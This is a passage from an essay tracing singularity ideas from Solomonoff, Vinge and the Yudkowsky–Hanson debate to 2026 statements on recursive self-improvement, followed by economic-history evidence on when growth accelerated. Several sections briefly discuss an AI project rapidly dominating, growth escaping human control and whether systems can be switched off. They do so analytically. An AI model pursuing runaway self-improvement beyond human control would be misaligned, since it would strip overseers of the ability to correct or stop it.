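His version of Good's assumption is that *A* is constant, so a given number of researchers can always halve the cost of computing in the same amount of time, however cheap computing has already become. If each halving were harder than the last, *A* would fall as *x* rose, and the infinity point would come later or disappear.

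Solomonoff's equations are close to those of Kremer's population loop, published eight years later, except that the number of researchers grows when computers get cheaper rather than when harvests improve. AI therefore speeds up growth in Solomonoff's model much as population did before births stopped keeping pace with output. This is a smaller break with the past than Good had in mind, because it doesn't require any single mind to be better than a human one.

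### Vinge's change in what thinks

Vernor Vinge presented his essay on the singularity in March 1993 at a symposium sponsored by NASA and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993), a copy of that essay, begins with the older idea that the acceleration of technological progress has been "the central feature of this century". Vinge used past progress mainly to estimate when greater-than-human intelligence would arrive. Computer hardware had improved very steadily for decades, and he thought it would soon be powerful enough to make such intelligence possible.

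He then proposed a new cause of acceleration, which was minds better than ours. Once they were driving progress, it would go much faster, and they would create still better minds "on a still-shorter time scale". He credited Good with having "captured the essence of the runaway". Vinge thought that without superhuman minds, people would get only a "glut of technical riches" that they never properly absorbed. He also listed more routes to superhuman intelligence than Good had. It might arise in computers, in large networks together with their users, in people closely linked to computers, or in people whose brains biologists had improved.

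Vinge compared the coming change to the rise of human life on Earth. Animals mostly adapt through natural selection, in which unsuccessful variations die out. People can test ideas in their imagination, so they can solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that machines running such tests at much higher speeds would differ from us as much as we differ from other animals. By this comparison, the Industrial Revolution was a smaller change, because people had the same brains before and after it. The analogy conveys how big a change Vinge expected, but it does not give a growth rate or show that testing ideas faster would keep producing better ones.

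Vinge also doubted that speed would be the most important difference. He called a human-like mind that merely ran faster "weak superhumanity", and asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach any human insight after a thousand years of dog life. Solomonoff's extra researchers are of this weaker kind, though he suggested as an afterthought that the parts of one large machine would cooperate better than separate people. Vinge's strongest claims about a future we can't foresee depend on minds that are qualitatively better.

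In the essay, Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, by 2023. He also wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and that later date is still four years away. He acknowledged the writer Charles Platt's remark that AI enthusiasts had been making similar claims for thirty years. AI systems now outperform people at many tasks, but Vinge did not specify how many tasks a machine must do better than a human to count as more intelligent, so people could still disagree in 2030 about whether he was right.

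Vinge also considered the possibility that the singularity might never happen. In that scenario, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work needed for further improvements. The result would be a golden age, but also "an end of progress". The older acceleration could not, in that case, continue indefinitely without machine designers.

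### The debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson

In late 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson debated self-improving AI in posts on their shared blog, Overcoming Bias. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works, later published the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is slang for sudden, runaway improvement. Both expected machine intelligence to change the world enormously, but they disagreed about whether past growth was a guide to how that would happen.

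Yudkowsky argued that it was a poor guide. People had improved their tools, methods and knowledge, but their brains had hardly changed in tens of thousands of years, whereas an AI could alter the equivalent of its own brain. In a post quoted in *Lossy self-improvement* (Lambert, 2026), Yudkowsky described recursion as what happens when someone gives an AI the problem of redesigning its own "cognitive algorithms". He thought the resulting feedback loop would either die out quickly or run away, and that a steady rate of growth in between would be an unlikely coincidence. A single project might therefore go from unimpressive to dominant before anyone else could catch up.

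Hanson accepted that growth could become very fast, since his own growth modes implied an economy that doubled in weeks, but he objected to the idea that one small group could produce such growth alone. He argued that people had long used tools to make better tools, and that the benefits had so far spread through trade and imitation. His example was Douglas Engelbart, the engineer whose team developed the computer mouse in the 1960s. Engelbart hoped that better computer tools would help his team build still better ones. The tools proved valuable, but other people copied them, and the team never pulled far ahead of the rest of the world.

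Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was too weak. A mouse makes some work easier, but it doesn't change the user's brain, and a small improvement in one part of the work soon runs into limits elsewhere. This explains why Engelbart's loop didn't run away, but it doesn't refute Hanson's general point, since any loop that fails to run away can be called too weak after the fact. But Hanson's long history of tools that spread gradually is only indirect evidence about a tool that can do research by itself, because no earlier tool could.

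They also disagreed about what makes a mind capable. Yudkowsky thought a few deep insights into the design of minds could make a large difference, while Hanson thought most ability came from a huge amount of accumulated detail, which one project could not gather quickly. Hanson saw a less than 1 percent chance that a single hand-built AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and he thought Yudkowsky put the chance above 10 percent.

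Events up to 2026 fit neither picture exactly. Lambert, an AI researcher, sees two or perhaps three laboratories forming an oligopoly, with access to the best models and the money to build the next ones. That is much more concentrated than Hanson's economy of many firms trading improvements. No single project has pulled away from its rivals either, though an explosion of the sort Yudkowsky described might not be visible before it started.

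### Company heads on the singularity

In June 2025 Altman wrote that AI tools were already helping researchers build better AI systems, which he called "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". He accepted that this was different from an AI system rewriting its own code without human help. Scientists were telling OpenAI that AI made them two or three times as productive. If AI made it possible to do ten years of research in a year or a month, he wrote, the rate of progress would obviously be very different.

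Altman's essay describes two other loops. Income from AI pays for more data centres, and robots may one day mine, transport and manufacture everything needed to build more robots. The robots are closer to Butler's machines than to Good's, because their numbers would grow exponentially but no faster unless something also kept improving them or the way they are made.

It is hard to say when a "larval" loop began, because the answer depends on how much of the research has to be done by machines before it counts. As early as 1993, Vinge wrote that computer-aided design had freed engineers from much of their routine work, and some of that work was designing computers.

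Elon Musk, the founder of the AI company xAI, made a bolder statement in January 2026, when he told a podcast that "we have entered the technological singularity", according to LaPresse (2026). He compared it to an event horizon, a point of no return. A few weeks later he was more cautious. Fortune (2026) reported that he saw "the very early stages of the singularity" in Moltbook, a social network where AI agents posted messages to one another.

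Demis Hassabis, who founded the AI laboratory DeepMind, now part of Google, said at the close of a Google event in May 2026 that "we're at the foothills of the singularity". He told Semafor that he used the word for "the era that we're in", and cited AI agents that had begun to work and faster progress in parts of science and mathematics. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), he also expects artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do whatever a human mind can, to have perhaps ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution and to arrive ten times faster. If the first stage of industrialisation lasted from 1750 to 1870, as in DeLong's account, ten times faster would mean about 12 years.

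Altman's July 2026 statement that the singularity had arrived was less specific. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) describes it as a claim that AI can now improve itself, but Altman did not say that in the remarks it quotes. He said he and his colleagues were now in the moment they used to talk about at lunch "in a very not-serious way".

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, defines recursive self-improvement more exactly in *When AI builds itself*, as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy. The company says that AI is already speeding up its work, but "we are not there yet". *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, June 2026) reported that Anthropic wanted AI laboratories, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown if models began to build their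 own successors.

Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) makes the same distinction. In August 2026 people still chose the research goals, checked the results and ran the computing centres, though parts of the loop were beginning to work. Some researchers were starting companies to close the loop. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, was leaving with several colleagues to found Discovery Loop, which planned to use its automated research system first to improve its own AI designs.

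Nobody in this group has shown that AI now designs its successors alone, and both Altman and Anthropic said that it did not yet do so when they wrote. They disagree about whether the singularity has begun partly because they start counting from different points. In Solomonoff's model, for example, the time for computing costs to halve has fallen only from 4 years to about 3.6 a year after machines join the research, so the loop has started but almost nobody would be able to detect it.

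### Objections from 2026

The AI researcher and critic Gary Marcus replied to Altman and Musk in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*. He complains that neither has defined "singularity" and considers several possible definitions. One is growth beyond human control, but Marcus argues that people can still switch the systems off. Another is Good's ultraintelligent machine, which would far surpass the best humans at everything. Marcus finds the idea that AI does this "laughable".

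This is a fair answer to the claim that Good's explosion is under way. It is a weaker answer to the claim that acceleration has begun, because a research loop could run very fast while people kept control of the power supply. The loop also doesn't require machines to reach Good's threshold. In Solomonoff's model, large numbers of cheap machines with roughly human ability in one field are enough.

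Electrek (2026), an electric-vehicle news site, criticizes Musk for predicting in 2024 that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2025, then moving the date to 2026 when it didn't. His record is reason enough not to treat his announcements as evidence. Good's guess of 1978 was also wrong, by decades, but his argument has to be judged separately from his date.

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) raises a problem for Good's second step, which treats the design of machines as a single activity. Much recent progress comes from having models attempt problems, checking their answers automatically, and reinforcing the patterns that led to right answers. This works well for code and mathematics, where a program can do the checking. But AI researchers must also choose which ideas to test, decide what evidence would settle a question, and recognise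 when an approach has failed. Salvaggio cites an experiment in which AI agents handled the engineering but did badly at these other tasks. If machines take over only the tasks that a program can check, the rest of the research will still go only as fast as people can do it.

Salvaggio also doubts that many copies of one model amount to a large research community. Copies with the same training tend to settle on the same ideas, so the process can become like a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker. Solomonoff, by contrast, thought that a machine with *n* times the processing power of a human would be worth much more than *n* scientists, because its parts could share everything they knew, while human scientists are limited to speech, which conveys much less. In his model, each machine counts toward *c* as one person of the same ability. If ten thousand copies were worth only a hundred different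 people, the loop would start much later and run more slowly.

Other sceptics accept that AI is improving itself but question whether the effect is large enough. Lambert expects AI to make much of the engineering easier and the leading laboratories to progress rapidly for a year or more, but he does not expect a fast takeoff. The technology writer Ramez Naam estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the feedback loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He still expects AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology, and says he could be wrong because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated its progress.

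## What economic history shows about when growth sped up

We can use the historical record to test the claim that growth began to accelerate around 1800, though not to determine whether AI will speed it up. England is a good place to start because the Industrial Revolution began in Britain and English records of wages and population go back to the thirteenth century.

### English productivity from 1250 to 1870

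In *When Did Growth Begin*, Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025) estimated how productivity changed in England over six centuries. Productivity is the output people get from a given amount of land, labour and capital. It is a better measure of technology than total output, which can grow just by adding workers and machines. But better institutions, foreign trade and colonial exploitation can also raise productivity.

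Nobody measured output in medieval England, so the three economists worked from the wages of unskilled building workers and the size of the population. Because land is limited, wages fall as the population grows. In its simplest form the relationship is

*w* = *c* − *sl* + *a*

where *w* is the logarithm of the real wage, *l* the logarithm of the number of workers, *a* the logarithm of productivity and *c* a constant. The slope *s* measures how steeply wages fall as the workforce grows. Anyone who knows *w*, *l* and *s* can work out how *a* has changed.

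The slope estimate comes from the Black Death, which reached England in 1348 and cut the population by about a third. Comparing the 1340s with the 1360s gives a slope of 0.70. The comparison skips the 1350s because a law of 1351 had tried to hold wages at their old level. On that slope, wages should rise by 62 percent if the population halves and productivity stays the same. If wages rose by 80 percent instead, productivity would have to be about 11 percent higher.

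Between 1300 and 1450 repeated plagues halved England's population, and wages rose a great deal. As the population recovered, wages fell, and by 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300. If productivity had grown, the same number of workers would have earned more. Later in the seventeenth century wages and population began to rise together, which had not happened before.

The full model adds capital, allows for errors in the records and lets population respond to wages. It gives these results:

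| Period | Productivity growth per decade | 95 percent range | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1250–1600 | 0% | −1% to 1% | – |
| 1600–1800 | 2% | 1% to 4% | About 350 years |
| 1810–1860 | 5% | 3% to 8% | About 140 years |

This is very slow growth by modern standards. At 2 percent a decade, productivity rises only about 13 percent in 60 years.

The 1600 date is also uncertain. In the simplest version of the model, there is a 59 percent chance that growth began before 1640 and a 73 percent chance that it began before 1680. But 1600 is the most likely single date in every version that Bouscasse and colleagues tried. They also cite separate research showing that the share of English workers in agriculture was stable through the sixteenth century and began a long decline at about the same time.

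If they are right, growth began almost a century before the Glorious Revolution of 1688, the change of regime that some economists credit with making property secure enough for growth. It also began about 150 years before the feedback between theory and practice turned positive in Koschnick's test of Mokyr's theory. Mokyr's loop may explain why growth continued, but something else probably started it. Possible causes include Henry VIII's seizure of monastic land, cheap printed books and the growth of foreign trade. London grew from 55,000 people in 1520 to 475,000 in 1670. The possible causes are so close together in time that dating the start of growth can't show which of them was responsible.

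The estimate of zero growth in England before 1600 does not rule out an older, much slower acceleration. In Kremer's figures, world population grew 0.6 percent a decade between 1200 and 1500. A Malthusian model with this slope would then imply productivity growth of about 0.4 percent a decade, or a doubling in roughly 1,700 years. England's records are too noisy to distinguish such slow growth from none.

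### How the estimate changed between versions

The same economists had earlier reached quite different estimates. The June 2021 version of *When Did Growth Begin* estimated that productivity grew 4 percent a decade after 1600 and 18 percent a decade after 1810. Their November 2022 slides gave rates of 3 and 4 percent, with the second change in 1760, and the March 2023 version gave 3 and 6 percent. All three showed zero growth before 1600.

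| Version | Growth per decade after 1600 | Growth per decade after the second date | Second date | Doubling times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 4% | 18% | 1810, chosen for best fit | 180 and 42 years |
| November 2022 | 3% | 4% | 1760 | 230 and 180 years |
| March 2023 | 3% | 6% | 1760, assumed | 230 and 120 years |
| 2025, main estimate | 2% | 5% | 1810, assumed | 350 and 140 years |
| 2025, importance of land held constant | 3% | 16% | 1810, assumed | 230 and 47 years |

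Most of the difference comes from how the model treats land. England had about 6 million people in 1740 and almost 20 million in 1860. The 2021 version used the relationship between population and wages estimated from the Black Death, which implied that this increase alone would have cut wages by about 57 percent. Wages rose instead, so in that version productivity must have grown very fast to offset the effect of population growth.

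The later versions allow land to matter less to output as coal and steam replaced firewood, draught animals and human muscle. In the 2025 estimates, 10 percent more land would have raised output by about 5 percent in 1760 but by less than 3 percent in 1860. Using the 1860 estimate, the same increase in population cuts wages by only about 42 percent, so much less productivity growth is needed to explain why wages rose.

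Both approaches show that the English economy grew much faster after industrialisation, but they classify the cause differently. Bouscasse and colleagues write that the choice depends on how detailed a model one wants, since the simpler model counts the escape from scarce land as productivity and the fuller one counts it separately as structural change. There is a good case for using the simpler model to judge when technology sped up. The steam engine was a technology, and one of its most important effects was to free the economy from its dependence on land, so an estimate that leaves this out understates the Industrial Revolution.

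The fuller model also assumes that the importance of land stayed constant until 1760, although coal already supplied 61 percent of energy in England and Wales by 1750. Much of that coal heated homes and furnaces rather than driving machines, so its effect on the need for land is hard to judge. If land had already begun to matter less, some of the 2 percent growth after 1600 may also have come from structural change.

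Estimates of productivity growth between 1500 and 1850 depend heavily on the method. The 2021 version puts growth at about 440 percent, the 2023 version at 130 percent and the published version at 95 percent. The economic historian Gregory Clark had earlier estimated that productivity was no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. His estimate is lower partly because of an error in his 2010 series, which made productivity appear to drop by more than a fifth between 1540 and 1550.

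The second turning date is less certain than the first. In 2021 the economists tried many pairs of dates, and 1600 and 1810 fitted best. In 2023 they set the second date at 1760, the traditional start of the Industrial Revolution, and in 2025 they set it at 1810. Because the published study takes 1810 as given, it measures how much faster productivity grew after that date but is not independent evidence that growth sped up in that decade. In 2023 they also tested a model with only one break, which gave a 54 percent probability that the break came between 1570 and 1670 and a 39 percent probability that it came between 1760 and 1860.

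The interpretation changed along with the numbers. In 2021 Bouscasse and colleagues argued that so large a jump contradicted Kremer's picture of gradual acceleration and showed that the Industrial Revolution really was revolutionary. In a short essay on a later version, Steinsson called the increase in productivity growth at that time "minimal". A rise from 2 to 5 percent is much easier to reconcile with a smooth curve than a rise from 4 to 18 percent. The model also assumes a constant average growth rate between breaks, so it would show even a smooth acceleration as a series of steps.

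It is still reasonable to treat the years after 1760 as a turning point, because land became less important to production. In a Malthusian economy, steady productivity growth raises wages only until population growth cancels any further gain. Bouscasse and colleagues calculate that productivity growth of 6 percent a decade would eventually have raised wages fourfold in the pre-industrial economy, but 18-fold once land mattered as little as it did in 1860. Growth that began in 1600 could have ended like the golden ages of ancient Greece or Song China, which lasted a few centuries before living standards fell back, but the declining importance of land made that much less likely.

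### Garfinkel's doubts about a long hyperbola

England's records provide little evidence about whether the whole world's growth had been speeding up for ten thousand years. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel tested the hypothesis of hyperbolic growth, in which the world economy's growth rate tended to rise in proportion to its size from the beginning of farming until the twentieth century. He found very little support for it. He accepts that growth sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but thinks a single transition explains this at least as well as long-run hyperbolic growth.

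Garfinkel's main objection is to the data. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all derive from one speculative paragraph in a much older book. The figures for the next two thousand years are not much better. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who disagreed with Garfinkel on most other points, accepted in the comments that an error of a factor of 1.5 in the population estimate for AD 1 could remove the evidence that growth sped up after that date.

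Whether population growth sped up after AD 1 depends on the estimate for that year. Suppose, using figures from earlier in this history, that there were 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500. Growth then averaged about 0.04 percent a year before AD 1 and 0.06 percent afterwards, so it sped up. If the population in AD 1 was instead 255 million, growth slowed from about 0.04 percent a year to 0.03 percent.

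No plausible error of this kind could remove the later acceleration. World population has grown about 0.6 percent a year since 1500, more than ten times the average rate of the previous eleven thousand years. The dispute is about whether the acceleration continued an older trend or was new.

Garfinkel thinks farming and industrial societies grew for different reasons. Farmers mostly increased output by clearing land, spreading better crops and animals, and slowly improving their methods. They depended on plants for energy, and organised research played almost no part. He therefore thinks Kremer's model overstates how much invention contributed to early growth. He also points out that the arrival of potatoes and maize from the Americas after 1492 raised the Old World's population, and that this unusual event makes the start of the modern acceleration harder to interpret.

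Christiano replied that a long list of differences makes a sudden transition less likely, unless they all had some reason to change together. Garfinkel answered that they did all change within a few centuries and may have caused one another. For example, the economic historian Robert Allen argues that trade raised English wages, and that high wages and cheap coal made it profitable to invent labour-saving machines. Garfinkel admitted that such accounts are never entirely satisfying.

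They also disagreed about the period after 1500, when the data are better. Christiano argued that growth rose over several centuries, as continuous acceleration predicts. Garfinkel replied that a single transition lasting a few hundred years would look much the same. This seems right, so settling the argument would require data from before 1500, which are mostly guesswork.

### Roodman's reply

In a comment on Garfinkel's post, Roodman objected that the post tested too narrow a claim. In Roodman's model of world output, the growth rate is proportional to the size of the economy raised to a power, *B*, which he estimates at 0.55. Garfinkel mostly tested whether *B* equals 1, but growth accelerates with any *B* above 0, so evidence against a *B* of 1 is not evidence against acceleration.

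Garfinkel accepted this criticism. When he fitted a similar equation to population figures up to 1700, he got a range for *B* of roughly −0.2 to 0.5. That range excludes 1 but includes both steady exponential growth (a *B* of 0) and a good deal of acceleration. He did not put much weight on the result because the population figures are so poor.

Roodman is right that whether growth has been accelerating depends only on the sign of *B*, but forecasts also depend heavily on its size. An economy growing 3 percent a year would reach infinity in 1/(0.03 × *B*) years, which is about 33 years if *B* is 1, 61 years if it is 0.55 and more than 330 years if it is 0.1. A small positive *B* would support the idea that acceleration began very long ago but give almost no reason to expect a singularity this century.

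He also thought that Garfinkel's comparison lacked a proper statistical test. Any curve will fit any history if the analyst can put every mismatch down to chance, so a model has to specify which random errors it allows. Roodman's model does this, but it fitted the nineteenth century poorly. He told Garfinkel that growth may well have accelerated in episodes. Karnofsky, in *A note on historical economic growth*, suggests that perfect information might show some periods of continuous acceleration and others that look like separate modes.

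### Whether the Industrial Revolution was on trend

AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* looks at the same question with a simpler method, plotting the economy's size against its doubling time. It uses DeLong's estimates of world output, without his allowance for new kinds of products. In these figures, each doubling of the economy multiplied its percentage growth rate by 1.4 to 1.7. That corresponds to a *B* of 0.5 to 0.75 in Roodman's equation, which includes his estimate of 0.55. The two results are not independent, though, because both depend on similar guesses about early populations.

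AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends* (2020) finds that the Industrial Revolution is almost exactly on the earlier trend on this kind of graph. The group calls the analysis "very crude" and says it has no considered view. The graph is a much weaker test than Roodman's, whose result it seems to contradict. Growth rates in DeLong's series vary by five orders of magnitude, so even a large departure looks small, as it does on Roodman's own graph.

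The trend is also a poor guide to dates. AI Impacts extrapolated growth from different periods to calculate when it would become infinite. The years from AD 1 to 500 gave a date between 1700 and 2000, the years from 500 to 1000 gave about 2100, and those from 1300 to 1950 gave the late twentieth century. These dates are close for forecasts made so far ahead, but they differ by up to four centuries, which is far too much to tell whether a change around 1800 came early, late or on time.

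### Turning dates by measure

Energy use is the measure that best fits the traditional date. Adams had no good coal figures for the years before 1820. The historian E. A. Wrigley has since estimated how much energy people in England and Wales used from 1560 onward, and Bouscasse and colleagues reproduce the totals. They give these yearly growth rates:

| Period | All energy | Coal | Everything else |
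|---|---|---|---|
| 1560–1700 | 0.7% | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| 1700–1750 | 0.6% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 1750–1800 | 1.6% | 2.2% | 0.4% |
| 1800–1850 | 2.6% | 2.9% | 0.6% |

Total energy use took more than a century to double before 1750, but only about 27 years in the first half of the nineteenth century. Part of this acceleration came from coal's growing share of the total. Coal use had been growing faster than use of other sources since at least 1560, and its share rose from 11 percent then to half in 1700 and 92 percent in 1850. Coal use also grew faster after 1750 than before, which added to the acceleration. Wrigley's dates are 50 years or more apart, so the acceleration could have begun some time before or after 1750.

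The latest of the commonly cited dates is about 1950. *The Trajectory of the Anthropocene* (Steffen, Broadgate and colleagues, 2015) plots 24 indicators from 1750 to 2010. Twelve describe human activity, such as population and energy use, and twelve describe the planet, such as carbon dioxide in the air and the loss of tropical forest. Many of the curves turn sharply upward in the mid-twentieth century, a change known as the Great Acceleration.

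Steady exponential growth can produce a sharp upward turn on such a graph even if the percentage growth rate never rises. Some of the quantities, including world population, did grow at a faster percentage rate after the Second World War. But environmental damage also builds up. If emissions of a gas grow 2 percent a year, people release as much in the latest 35 years as in all the years before. These indicators show when human activity became large compared with the planet, which can be long after it began to grow quickly.

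| Measure | When growth sped up | What the date is based on |
|---|---|---|
| English productivity | About 1600, and again around 1810 | Wages and population, with the second date assumed |
| British income per head | Unclear before 1700; about 1830 for faster growth | Estimates of national income |
| Energy use in England and Wales | After about 1750 | Estimates for five years between 1560 and 1850 |
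| World output | 1730 and 1903, or one long change centred on 2020, in Hanson's fits; no clear break in AI Impacts' trend | Population estimates and rough incomes |
| Human pressure on the environment | About 1950 | 24 indicators from 1750 to 2010 |

Most of the dates in this table are compatible. English productivity could begin to grow in 1600, energy use could speed up after 1750, and incomes could start growing faster only in the 1830s, because a growing population absorbed much of the gain. Building workers' wages fell slightly between 1730 and 1800 while productivity was rising. More data would not settle which date to choose, because that depends on whether one cares more about the early origins of the change or about the point in the nineteenth century when ordinary people could feel it.

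Other disagreements are about facts. Stephen Broadberry and colleagues estimate that British income per head grew slowly but steadily from 1270. This contradicts the Nobel Prize account of Mokyr's work, which describes almost no growth between the early fourteenth and early eighteenth centuries. Since the 1980s, economic historians have also lowered their estimates of British growth during the Industrial Revolution. If their estimates of nineteenth-century output are unchanged, slower growth leading up to it means that Britain was already richer by the mid-eighteenth century than earlier estimates implied, and that more of its growth came before then.

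We may never know whether world growth was already speeding up before 1500. Archaeologists can estimate past populations by counting radiocarbon-dated remains, on the assumption that more people leave more behind. Garfinkel found that these counts often show isolated regional bursts of growth, which he thinks fit a smooth worldwide curve rather poorly. Christiano doubts that the method works when people change how they live, because farmers and hunters leave different kinds of remains. Garfinkel himself thinks there is about a one in three chance that the counts are useless for telling the two views apart.

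## Whether the acceleration stopped in the twentieth century

Records for the past two centuries are much better than those from before 1500, and they show surprisingly little acceleration in the richest countries. According to Roodman, income per person in the United States has grown an average of 1.7 percent a year since 1820. That has made the average American about 29 times as rich as in 1820, but the growth rate has hardly changed for well over a century. If advances in technology speed up further advances, a country with computers and research laboratories should be growing much faster than it did with steam engines and telegraphs.

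### Steady growth at the frontier

The United States is a good test because it has long been one of the most technologically advanced countries, so its growth has depended on new ideas. A country that is behind can grow quickly by copying what others have invented and then slow down as it catches up, as Japan did after the Second World War.

The economist Charles Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, puts American growth at around 2 percent a year for the past 150 years. If that and the 1.7 percent figure are both right, growth averaged only about 1 percent a year between 1820 and 1870. So income growth sped up in the nineteenth century, but it had probably stopped accelerating long before 1918, Shalizi's end date for the singularity.

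*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) lists inventions since the 1870s, from electric light and the internal combustion engine to antibiotics, transistors and the internet, in a passage reproduced in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026). As far as Jones can tell, none of them changed the long-run growth rate. A desktop computer now has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet growth stayed near 2 percent. Without these inventions, growth might have fallen.

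The world economy's growth rate kept rising for longer, until about 1960, when it reached roughly 5 percent a year. It rose because population was growing unusually fast and many poorer countries were catching up. At that rate output doubles in 14 years, whereas the doubling that ended in 2019 took 19 years.

### The broken link in the population loop

In a 2019 essay, *1960: The Year The Singularity Was Cancelled*, the blogger Scott Alexander argued that these facts have a common cause. He plotted the time the world economy took to double against the number of years before 2020, on logarithmic axes. For thousands of years the points stay close to a straight line heading for a doubling time of zero in the early twenty-first century. Around 1960 they leave the line, and doubling times stop falling.

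The graph exaggerates how clear the break is, because counting back from 2020 stretches the last few decades across a large part of the axis. If the count starts from 2050 or 2100 instead, the latest points bunch together and a straight line passes close to them. But Paul Christiano drew a version with the size of the economy on the horizontal axis, which needs no reference year, and it shows the same pattern.

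Alexander's explanation is that the population loop broke. While it worked, extra output let more children survive, and the larger population had more ideas. The link from output to children then failed in two stages. First, output began to grow faster than the population biologically could, so incomes rose. Later, richer parents chose to have fewer children than they could afford. After that, extra output made people richer without increasing the population. Alexander points out that machines such as tractors replaced some of the missing workers but couldn't invent things.

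Alexander thinks Britain left the accelerating path around 1900, about 60 years before the world did, because its birth rate fell earlier. This helps explain why American incomes had settled into steady growth long before the 1950s, when world population growth was still speeding up. Most inventions came from a few rich countries where births had already slowed.

The broken link is only part of the explanation, because population kept rising. In Kremer's model, technology grows at a rate proportional to population. World population went from 3.0 billion in 1960 to 7.8 billion in 2020, so technology should have been improving 2.6 times as fast in 2020 as in 1960, and it clearly wasn't. Something must have made each person's ideas contribute less to the growth rate.

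### Why steady growth needs more and more researchers

Jones's answer is that improvements get harder to find as technology advances. In the simplest version of the model,

growth rate of technology = *R* / *A*^*β*

where *R* is the number of researchers, *A* is the level of technology and *β* (beta) measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If *β* is zero, twice as many researchers produce twice the growth rate for as long as they keep working. Jones's estimate for the whole American economy is about 3. Each time technology doubles, the next 1 percent improvement then takes eight times as much research.

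With *β* at 3, technology can grow steadily at 1 percent a year only if the number of researchers grows 3 percent a year, doubling about every 23 years. If the number of researchers stays fixed, technology's annual growth rate falls to half a percent after 33 years and a quarter of a percent after a century.

In Jones's model, the long-run rate of economic growth depends on how fast the number of researchers grows, not on how many there are. A population that grows at a constant rate therefore produces steady economic growth, however large it becomes. Economic growth keeps accelerating only if the population grows at an ever higher rate, and that stopped when births no longer rose with output.

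American population growth has actually fallen, from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s. Roodman sees this fourfold drop as a problem for Jones, since income growth did not fall with it. Part of Jones's reply is that ideas cross borders, so Americans benefit from research done elsewhere. The rest is that Americans found other sources of growth, most of which are temporary. Jones divides the 2 percent growth in American income per person since the 1950s roughly as follows:

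| Source of growth | Percentage points a year | Why it cannot continue indefinitely |
|---|---|---|
| A larger share of people doing research | 0.7 | The share cannot exceed 100 percent |
| More education | 0.5 | Years of schooling have already levelled off |
| Less waste of talent and other resources | 0.3 | The best possible use is a limit |
| Population growth | 0.3 | It can continue only while population grows |
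| A larger share of people in paid work | 0.2 | The share cannot exceed 100 percent |

If population growth were the only remaining source of growth, incomes would eventually grow just 0.3 percent a year. On this account, the 2 percent growth that looks like a stable law came from a long series of one-off gains, which added up to such a steady total partly by coincidence.

Jones calls the accounting "back of the envelope". The split between research and population depends on the assumption that doubling the number of researchers eventually raises income by 26 percent. Studies of migrants settling in different regions suggest a much stronger effect, between 62 and 146 percent. Population growth of 1 percent a year would then sustain income growth of 0.7 to 1.3 percent. Jones thinks such studies may overstate the effect, because one region's gain can be another's loss.

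The temporary sources of growth appear to be running down. Research employment in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, grew 4.1 percent a year from 1981 to 2003 but 2.8 percent a year from 2003 to 2018. Birth rates in many countries are too low to sustain the population. The model with *β* at 3 implies that if technology were growing 1 percent a year and the number of researchers began to fall 1 percent a year, technology would never improve by more than another 59 percent.

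Much talent is still unused, however. Only one or two people in a thousand do research, and in 2016 women made up less than 12 percent of American inventors. Jones calculates that as China, India and other countries develop, the world could have three to seven times as many researchers, which might add 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points to growth for a century.

### Whether ideas are getting harder to find

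*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known test of Jones's assumption. It compares how fast various technologies improved with how much research went into them. If research had stayed equally productive, more of it should have brought faster improvement.

Their clearest case is Moore's law. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971, but by the end of the period each doubling took 18 times as much research as in the early 1970s. If researchers had stayed as productive as they were at the start, the number would by then have been doubling about every six weeks. This is a mild case of ideas getting harder to find, with a *β* of 0.2. Each doubling raised the research needed for the next by about 15 percent, which compounds to a roughly 18-fold increase over 21 doublings.

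The same pattern appears in crop yields, treatments for cancer and heart disease, and the records of individual firms. Corn and soybeans have a *β* of around 6 or 7. In the American economy as a whole, research effort has risen more than twentyfold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has been flat or falling.

This is strong evidence that research brings less productivity growth than it used to, but productivity is an indirect measure of ideas. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, asked separately whether research still produces ideas and whether ideas still produce growth. They matched patents to census records of American firms from 1977 to 2021. Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research spending rose, and so did two measures of patent quality. When a firm spent 10 percent more on research in the late 1970s, it typically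 got about 2.6 percent more patents. By the mid-2010s, it got about 4.8 percent more.

Fort and colleagues also found that firms whose stock of patents grew faster had faster growth in sales per worker. This link had not weakened, but the growth that patents did not account for had declined. Earlier studies had found that patents per researcher were falling. Fort and colleagues saw a similar decline among firms listed on the stock market, but those firms account for a shrinking share of patents.

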